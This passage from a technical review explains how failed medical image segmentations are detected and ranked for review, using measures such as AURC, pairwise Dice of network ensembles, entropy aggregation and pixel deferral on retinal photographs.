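where S is the Dice score of the scan's mask and S₀ is the average Dice on familiar scans. Lower is better. Suppose S₀ is 0.9 and four unfamiliar scans have Dice scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Accepting all four gives a drop of (0 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.3. Rejecting the two bad ones gives 0.

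On the MRI tests, entropy had the lowest average AUROC of the seven detectors, 0.47, but the best performance drop, −0.01, meaning the masks it accepted were slightly better than those on familiar scans. On lung nodules in CT, it had the worst drop of the seven, 0.29, though accepting every scan would have given 0.38.

The new score does not reward a detector for keeping good masks. In the example with four scans, rejecting all of them also gives 0, even though two of the masks are good. A hospital would want to know how many usable masks each detector rejects.

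*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) studied a liver network already in routine use at a cancer centre in Texas. Three readers rated its masks from 1 to 5. The average was 4.47 on 400 scans from the centre's own database, where 3% of masks failed, and 4.49 on 100 scans from 69 outside sites in seven countries, where 5% failed. The causes were mostly anatomy and disease, such as an enlarged liver, large cysts or many metastases, so an alarm for unfamiliar scanners would often have been false and might have missed failures on the centre's own scanners.

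### Including the mask in the distance

A distance can be based on features of the mask as well as the image. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) compared several such distances in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. They trained nnU-Nets on prostate and hippocampus MRI from one site each and tested them on scans from other sites. Their main scores all use the Mahalanobis distance but compute it from different features.

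One set of features describes only the shape of the predicted mask, such as how round or flat it is. The reference values come from expert masks, so an implausibly shaped prostate mask gets a high score even if the image looks normal. The other features come from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network trained on unlabeled images. Joham and colleagues used it in three ways: on the whole image, on only the parts under the mask, and on those parts with the mask drawn on the image in orange.

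They ranked the scans within each site and measured how far the area under the risk-coverage curve was from that of a perfect ranking. Zero is perfect, and the values are multiplied by 100:

| Features | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Image under the mask | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Image under the mask, with the mask drawn on it | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Shape of the mask only | 2.8 | 2.6 |

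The whole-image features mostly captured how a site's scans look, which does little to help find the bad masks there. Focusing on the mask cut the error on the prostate by more than half. The prostate sites had only 12 to 30 scans each, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little.

The prostate sites also show that a scan's appearance can be a poor predictor of mask quality. The network was trained on scans taken with a surface coil. Three of the other sites used an endorectal coil, and Mehrtash and colleagues' network had failed on scans of that kind. Mean Dice at these three sites was 0.18, 0.63 and 0.89, though the sites scoring 0.63 and 0.89 used magnets of the same strength. A rule that rejected endorectal scans would have discarded good masks along with nearly useless ones.

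Ranking all the sites together can hide this weakness. A detector that ranks every scan from the worst site last will get a good pooled score, even if it cannot tell good masks from bad ones within any site. One whole-image method scored 5.5 on the pooled prostate scans but 7.5 within sites. Pooling different noise levels inflates an AUROC in the same way. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both pooled and within-site scores, because a team that reviews scans from many hospitals benefits from knowing which hospital to check first.

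Shape features suit organs, whose normal form is fairly predictable. Joham and colleagues expect them to be less useful for lesions, which have no consistent shape. A brain bleed can be almost any size or shape, so a distance for Graham and colleagues' original problem would probably have to rely more on the image.

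## Using uncertainty to pick out failed segmentations for review

A hospital that can check only one scan in ten needs a score that puts its worst masks in that tenth. For this purpose, a noisy image or an unfamiliar scanner matters only if it makes the mask less accurate. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk et al., *Medical Image Analysis*, 2025) tests many scores on this task.

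### Six datasets, five with a shift

Zenk and colleagues used public scans and added a change between training and testing wherever they could:

| Dataset | Training cases | Test cases | Change in the test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 235 | 100 | Half are low-grade tumours, against 11% in training |
| Heart MRI | 190 | 450 | Most come from three other scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate MRI | 26 | 92 | Most come from other hospitals, some with endorectal coils |
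| COVID-19 lung CT | 160 | 109 | Most come from other hospitals |
| Kidney tumour CT | 367 | 122 | None |
| Brain tumour slices (2D) | 939 | 1,565 | Four in five have artificial damage |

The kidney scans needed no distribution shift because networks already fail on many ordinary kidney scans. The brain tumour slices are the only set with artificial corruption: a bias field, ghosting, spike artefacts or a geometric distortion. They measure 64 × 64 pixels, which makes experiments quick. The researchers trained the network for this set with mirrored copies but no degraded ones, so that the corruption would reduce its performance.

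For each dataset, they trained 25 networks, using five random seeds on each of five splits of the training data. The five networks that share a split form a true deep ensemble, and the five splits give five repetitions of every result.

Some earlier studies enlarged their test sets with masks that the researchers had damaged by hand. Zenk and colleagues reject this practice because the network did not produce these masks, so its uncertainty is unrelated to them, and because the masks may not resemble any mistake a network would make. They accept damaged images if the damage is realistic.

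### A risk-coverage curve for five scans

Suppose a network produces five masks with Dice scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20. Their errors, 1 − Dice, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80. The hospital accepts the scans one by one, starting with the most confident, and the risk at each step is the average error of the scans accepted so far:

| Errors in order of confidence | 20% accepted | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
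|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.05, 0.80, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.317 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the five risks. The top row shows the perfect order. In the middle row, two pairs of neighbours are swapped, which raises the area only slightly. In the bottom row, the worst mask is ranked second, a silent failure, and the others stay in the perfect order. That one mistake raises the area to 0.27, close to the 0.30 that a random order would give on average.

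Rank correlation, a common alternative to the AURC, does not account for how serious a ranking mistake is. Zenk and colleagues give the example of four scans with errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the ranks of the best two lowers the rank correlation by the same amount as swapping the worst two. The AURC is 0.335 for the perfect order and rises to 0.435 after the first swap, but only to 0.336 after the second. Unlike the AUROC, the AURC also needs no cut-off for what counts as a failure.

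### From a map to one number

Entropy gives a value for every voxel, and the hospital needs one for the scan. The simplest aggregation is the mean over the whole scan. Take two scans of 100,000 voxels, in each of which the network marks 1,000 voxels as tumour:

| | Entropy in predicted tumour | Entropy elsewhere | Mean over the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with a good mask | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
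| Scan with a bad mask | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

The network's uncertainty is five times as high for the bad tumour outline as for the good one, but the scan with the good outline has the higher mean uncertainty because background voxels outnumber tumour voxels by 99 to 1. The mean over the scan also increases with tumour size.

Averaging uncertainty only over the predicted structure ranks these two scans correctly. Zenk and colleagues leave out a band four voxels wide along the structure's boundary, since networks are often uncertain at the edge of a good mask. However, averaging this way also excludes any part of the tumour the network failed to mark.

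Pairwise Dice doesn't use the entropy at all. It takes the finished masks of the ensemble's members, computes the Dice score between every two of them, and averages:

pairwise Dice = sum of Dice(mask i, mask j) over all pairs / number of pairs

Averaging the Dice score over every pair of masks measures how closely the networks in an ensemble agree. Five networks give ten pairs. If three masks of 100 voxels each overlap by 90, 60 and 60 voxels, their pairwise Dice scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the average is 0.7. A low average warns that the segmentation may have failed. The same calculation works on masks from repeated dropout passes, which is how its inventors used it in 2019.

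Pairwise Dice excludes the background and depends sensibly on tumour size. If two networks draw a tumour one pixel apart, their Dice drops more when the tumour is small, just as a one-pixel error lowers Dice against the reference more for a small tumour. But pairwise Dice discards information, because a tumour probability of 0.51 at a voxel counts the same as 0.99.

### The ranking

Zenk and colleagues compared 22 combinations of a prediction method and a score. These are the AURC values for some of them, multiplied by 100, where lower is better:

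| Method | Brain | Heart | Prostate | COVID-19 | Kidney | 2D slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, mean entropy | 20.1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Dropout, mean entropy | 20.1 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 15.8 | 10.1 |
| Ensemble, mean entropy | 16.6 | 13.8 | 23.4 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| Ensemble, entropy in predicted structure | 12.5 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| One network, quality regression | 11.5 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
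| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 11.3 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 10.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The ensemble with pairwise Dice came first on all six datasets. On the COVID-19 scans it beat a single network's mean entropy by 12.5 points, so the masks the hospital accepted would have had a Dice score about 0.125 higher, averaged over all possible thresholds. Dropout with pairwise Dice was usually close behind and requires only one trained network.

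Mean entropy from a single network, the usual baseline, clearly beat a random order only on the heart and prostate scans. On the kidney scans, even the ensemble's mean entropy had a rank correlation of almost zero with the error, while pairwise Dice, computed from the same five networks, reached 0.75 in absolute value. Averaging the entropy over the predicted structure helped a great deal on the brain tumours but gave worse results on the COVID-19 scans and the 2D slices.

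The choice of score matters more on some datasets than on others. On the kidney scans, moving from one network to five lowered the AURC from 16.1 to 14.3, and replacing mean entropy with pairwise Dice lowered it to 8.4. On the prostate scans, moving to five networks lowered the AURC from 27.3 to 23.4, and pairwise Dice lowered it by only another 0.4.

The ranking hardly changed when the researchers measured error by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice, so pairwise Dice's lead does not seem to come from Dice also defining the error. The exception was the COVID-19 data, where a detector based on distance from the training scans sometimes came first. On most of the datasets, that detector was the best at recognising unfamiliar scans but unremarkable at finding bad masks.

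Quality regression trains a second network to predict the Dice score from an image and its mask. It did well on brain and kidney tumours but poorly on the prostate. A simpler method feeds five numbers, such as the size of the predicted structure and the number of separate pieces, into a random forest. For a single network, this cut the AURC from 16.1 to 11.5 on the kidney scans but raised it from 27.3 to 38.8 on the prostate scans. Zenk and colleagues suspect that the poor prostate result was due to the small training set of 26 scans. None of those scans came from an endorectal coil, so the forest had no examples of the failures that mattered most in the test.

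Pairwise Dice also misses some failures. In one kidney scan, the ensemble outlined tissue outside the kidneys and a kidney that wasn't there, but the score gave no sign of the error because the five networks agreed. On endorectal prostate scans, the networks tended to fail in different ways, which made the failures detectable. In the COVID-19 case that Zenk and colleagues show, Dice against the reference mask was low although the ensemble had found most of the lesions, possibly because the annotators at the other institution drew lesions differently. If so, the low Dice is partly due to the reference mask rather than the ensemble's segmentation.

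### What artificial damage did for dropout

On the artificially damaged slices, switching from a single run to dropout cut the AURC of mean entropy by a third, from 15.1 to 10.1. On the other five datasets, the same switch changed it by at most 0.7. A researcher who tested only the damaged slices would have concluded that dropout makes mean entropy much better at finding failures, but the results from the full scans don't support that conclusion.

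The comparison is confounded because the network for the slices was smaller, had a different dropout rate and had never trained on degraded images. Averaging the dropout passes may well also lower the AURC on corrupted slices simply by improving the masks. But the contrast is large enough to warrant caution in applying a ranking of uncertainty methods from corrupted images to images from a new hospital.

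### A better ranking or a better mask

The AURC depends on both the masks and their order, so a change in it may not reflect a change in the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In the five-scan example, the perfect order has an area of 0.14. If a different uncertainty method kept this order but lowered every mask's Dice score by 0.05, the area would be 0.19, which is worse than the 0.17 of the slightly wrong order. If all five masks had a Dice score of 0.90, the area would be 0.10 in any order.

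Zenk and colleagues want the measure to behave this way because a hospital cares about the masks it accepts. They check the ranking separately with rank correlations. The ensemble's mean entropy ordered the scans better than a single network's on every 3D dataset except the kidney scans, so better masks do not explain all of the ensemble's advantage.

Smith and Ferrie encountered the problem in driving scenes. They generated predictions from one segmentation network in 39 ways, using either a plain single run or various amounts of dropout, test-time augmentation and predictions from earlier video frames, alone or combined. The methods' failure detection scores roughly tracked the quality of their segmentations. For example, adding more earlier frames made failure detection worse, while calibration suffered much less. Smith and Ferrie attributed the worse failure detection to errors in aligning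 the old frames with the new one, which damaged the combined mask more than any improvement in the uncertainty could offset.

Developers of uncertainty methods sometimes argue that better uncertainty estimates justify a small loss of segmentation quality. Smith and Ferrie doubt this, at least for detecting failures. In their hardest task, which requires the network to separate individual cars and pedestrians, the plain single run was often the best choice.

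They also left random noise out of their test-time augmentation because it badly damaged the segmentation, probably since the network had never trained on noisy images. In medical studies too, noise added to measure uncertainty may create some of the errors that the uncertainty is then credited with finding.

Smith and Ferrie used no medical scans, but the mechanism they describe is general. Anyone who reports an AURC can guard against it by also reporting segmentation quality and a measure of ranking.

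### Other ways to average

In *ValUES* (2024), Kahl and colleagues treated aggregation as a choice that needs testing. They proposed sliding a small window over the uncertainty map and using the highest window average as the image's score, so that a large background doesn't dilute a compact region of high uncertainty. In the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, this method improved the ensemble's AURC from 16.6 to 14.0 on brain tumours but worsened it from 33.1 to 35.3 on the COVID-19 scans. Kahl and colleagues had also found that the best aggregation method depended on the dataset.

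Guarino and colleagues, whose March 2026 comparison covered ten datasets, worked out why common averages give misleading results. One popular score averages only the values above a fixed threshold. If two voxels have uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, only the first counts and the score is 0.8. If noise then raises both by 0.15, to 0.95 and 0.55, both count and the score drops to 0.75. The scan looks safer even though uncertainty has risen at every voxel. If this score falls as a corruption gets more severe, uncertainty could therefore be rising.

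Another score averages the uncertainty of the most uncertain tenth of the voxels, so it depends on how the scan is cropped. If 10 of 100 voxels have an uncertainty of 0.8 and the rest have none, the score is 0.8. If a wider crop adds 100 background voxels with no uncertainty, the top tenth has 20 voxels and the score falls to 0.4.

Guarino and colleagues propose scores that describe how the uncertainty is arranged. One computes the share of uncertainty that lies in clusters, another the share that lies along edges. These scores did better overall than the usual averages at finding both failures and unfamiliar images, but again no single score was best in every case. They therefore compute several scores for each image, learn which combinations are normal for familiar images, and flag any image whose combination is improbable. This method performed well across the datasets. In principle it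 could also flag an uncertainty map with suspiciously low values, which no simple average can do, though it would flag an unusually easy scan too.

All of these scores start from an uncertainty map, so the comparison does not include pairwise Dice. Smith and Ferrie's results add to the disagreement, since averaging over the whole image did slightly better overall than the window method on driving scenes. The amount of background may explain part of this, because nearly every pixel of a street scene belongs to some labelled object, whereas a tumour may fill only 1% of a scan.

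### Structures with no predicted region

Scoring each structure separately is more useful than scoring the scan if a network outlines many organs at once. *IMPACT-Seg* outlines 126 of them. Its developers tested several signals on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from outside the training data, counting a structure as failed if its Dice was below 0.7. For their 3D network the AUROCs were:

| Signal | CT | MRI |
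|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of five networks, inside the structure | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement of five networks, along its boundary | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Predicted volume only, smaller meaning riskier | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Entropy of one network, inside the structure | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of one network, along its boundary | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Flagging the smallest structures for review identified failures better than the 3D network's entropy did, but not better than the disagreement among five networks, measured inside the structure. Among structures of similar volume, disagreement still had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, while the AUROC for volume fell to between 0.57 and 0.70. This comparison, which few studies make, is good evidence that disagreement reflected more than size. A radiologist who reviewed the 20% of structures with the most disagreement would have seen 81% of the 3D network's failures.

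Those figures exclude structures that the network missed altogether. Each signal is an average over the region that the network predicts for a structure, so it can't be computed for a missed structure. The 3D network missed 88 structures, and the smaller network, which works on a few slices at a time, missed 75.

Such misses make up under 3% of the 3D network's failures in this dataset. Even if all 88 had been on CT and were treated as completely certain, the CT AUROC would fall only from 0.94 to about 0.90. For organs, a simple check can also catch these misses without an uncertainty estimate. A brain or liver should appear in nearly every scan of the right region, so software can flag any such scan in which the network finds none.

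No such list exists for lesions. If a network misses a small second tumour, there is no predicted region for that tumour over which to average the uncertainty, and the empty mask looks the same as the correct result for a patient who has no second tumour. The mean over the whole scan includes the missed tumour, but an entropy of 0.3 on each of 100 missed voxels adds only 0.00003 to the mean of a scan with a million voxels. Pairwise Dice helps only if some of the networks find the lesion and others don't.

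### Deferring pixels instead of scans

Maganti hands over the most uncertain pixels of each retinal photograph and keeps the rest. The study compares three rules for choosing them. The global rule defers every pixel above a fixed uncertainty. The adaptive rule defers a fixed share of each photograph, its most uncertain 25%. The third rule multiplies the uncertainty u by a factor that is large when the vessel probability p is close to 0.5:

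score = u × (1 − c), where c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Two pixels with the same uncertainty of 0.05 can have different scores. A pixel with p = 0.52 has c = 0.04 and a score of 0.048, while one with p = 0.92 has c = 0.84 and a score of 0.008. The rule therefore defers the borderline pixel, with p = 0.52, first.

| Uncertainty | Rule | Pixels deferred | Drop in error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 26.5% |
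| Dropout | Adaptive | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | With confidence | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Test-time augmentation | Global | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | Adaptive | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Test-time augmentation | With confidence | 12.1% | 55.1% |

In the best case for error removal, test-time augmentation with the adaptive rule, the error rate falls from 6.4% to 1.3% on the pixels that the network keeps. These figures imply that the quarter of pixels deferred to the reviewer contains about 85% of all the wrong pixels, but that 78% of the deferred pixels are correct. The reviewer has to find the wrong ones among pixels scattered along the edges of the vessels.

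For dropout, the third rule caught about 54% of the wrong pixels and the global rule about 51%, but the third rule deferred only a third as many pixels. This might be weaker evidence for dropout than it seems, because c comes from the predicted probability, which a plain network supplies in a single run. Maganti gives the plain network an AUROC of 0.500 for finding errors, the value for a network with no uncertainty output, although its probabilities could have served as one. Deferring by c alone would show how much the 30 dropout passes contribute.

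### Why calibration did not help

Temperature scaling left Maganti's ranking of the pixels by uncertainty unchanged, so the global and adaptive rules deferred the same pixels as before.

The third rule is different because temperature scaling changes c. Suppose one pixel has u = 0.02 and p = 0.80, and another has u = 0.05 and p = 0.93. Their scores are 0.008 and 0.007, so the first pixel ranks higher. Scaling with a constant of 1.35, which Maganti obtained for test-time augmentation, changes the probabilities to 0.74 and 0.87. The scores become 0.011 and 0.013, which reverses the order. Calibration can therefore affect deferral under this rule, but Maganti found that the effect was small.

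The argument about order is sound, but the experiment cannot show whether better calibration would have helped, because the scaling made calibration worse. The expected calibration error rose from 0.035 to 0.043 for dropout and from 0.035 to 0.039 for test-time augmentation, probably because it was already low and Maganti fitted the scaling constant on only four photographs.

### Degraded retinal photographs

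Maganti's mild degradation of the test photographs adds faint noise and a slight blur. The strong level has five times as much noise and a wider blur, and cuts the resolution by a factor of four. The adaptive rule gave these results:

| Degradation | Dice | AUROC for wrong pixels | Drop in error rate | Share of wrong pixels deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% | 59% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% | 31% |
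| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming that the rule again defers a quarter of the pixels. Deferring a random quarter would catch 25% of the errors. Deferring the most uncertain quarter catches 31% under mild degradation, so the uncertainty has become nearly worthless for this purpose, even though an AUROC of 0.648 sounds moderately useful. The AUROC barely differs between mild and strong degradation while the benefit of deferral triples, because the AUROC covers the whole ranking and deferral depends only on the top quarter.

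Deferral works best when the errors are few enough to fit into the review budget. If 60 of 100 pixels are wrong and the reviewer checks 25, at least 35 of the 75 accepted pixels are wrong, even with a perfect ranking. Maganti attributes the limited benefit of deferral under strong degradation to most pixels being wrong.

This may be true of the vessels but not of the whole image. Vessels fill only 10 to 15% of a retinal photograph. Suppose 120 of 1,000 pixels are vessel, and a network marks 12 of these and nothing else. Its Dice is 0.18, close to the reported value, yet 89% of its pixels are correct. Deferring a quarter of the pixels for review, or 250, leaves enough room for all 108 missed vessel pixels. But if that quarter contains 44% of them, as in the table, the other 61 stay in the segmentation, labelled as background with low uncertainty, and nobody will review them. Maganti calls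 such confident misses the most important failure to explain to a hospital before it uses the system.

The degraded results most probably describe dropout. On clean photographs, Maganti reports a Dice of 0.763 or 0.764 for dropout and 0.768 for test-time augmentation, and the table starts from 0.764. The drop in the error rate also suggests dropout, since 45.6% is close to dropout's 42.4% under the adaptive rule and far from the 79.5% for test-time augmentation. The match is imperfect, because dropout's AUROC on the clean photographs is 0.722 in the main comparison but 0.765 in this table. A separate experiment on the number of passes gives 0.838 with a somewhat higher Dice, presumably from another trained network.

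Test-time augmentation, the method that Maganti recommends, may never have been tested on the noisy or blurred images. Differences of a few hundredths between AUROCs in this study deserve little weight, because dropout's AUROC on clean photographs varies by more than 0.1.

Maganti suggests flagging whole photographs instead of deferring pixels if the AUROC that a hospital monitors falls below about 0.70. By that rule, even the mild degradation would have ended pixel deferral. It is uncertain whether flagging whole photographs would then work. Maganti found that average uncertainty was higher on photographs with lower Dice, but in a test without added degradation. On the scans of Zenk and colleagues, average uncertainty was one of the weakest scores for finding a bad mask.
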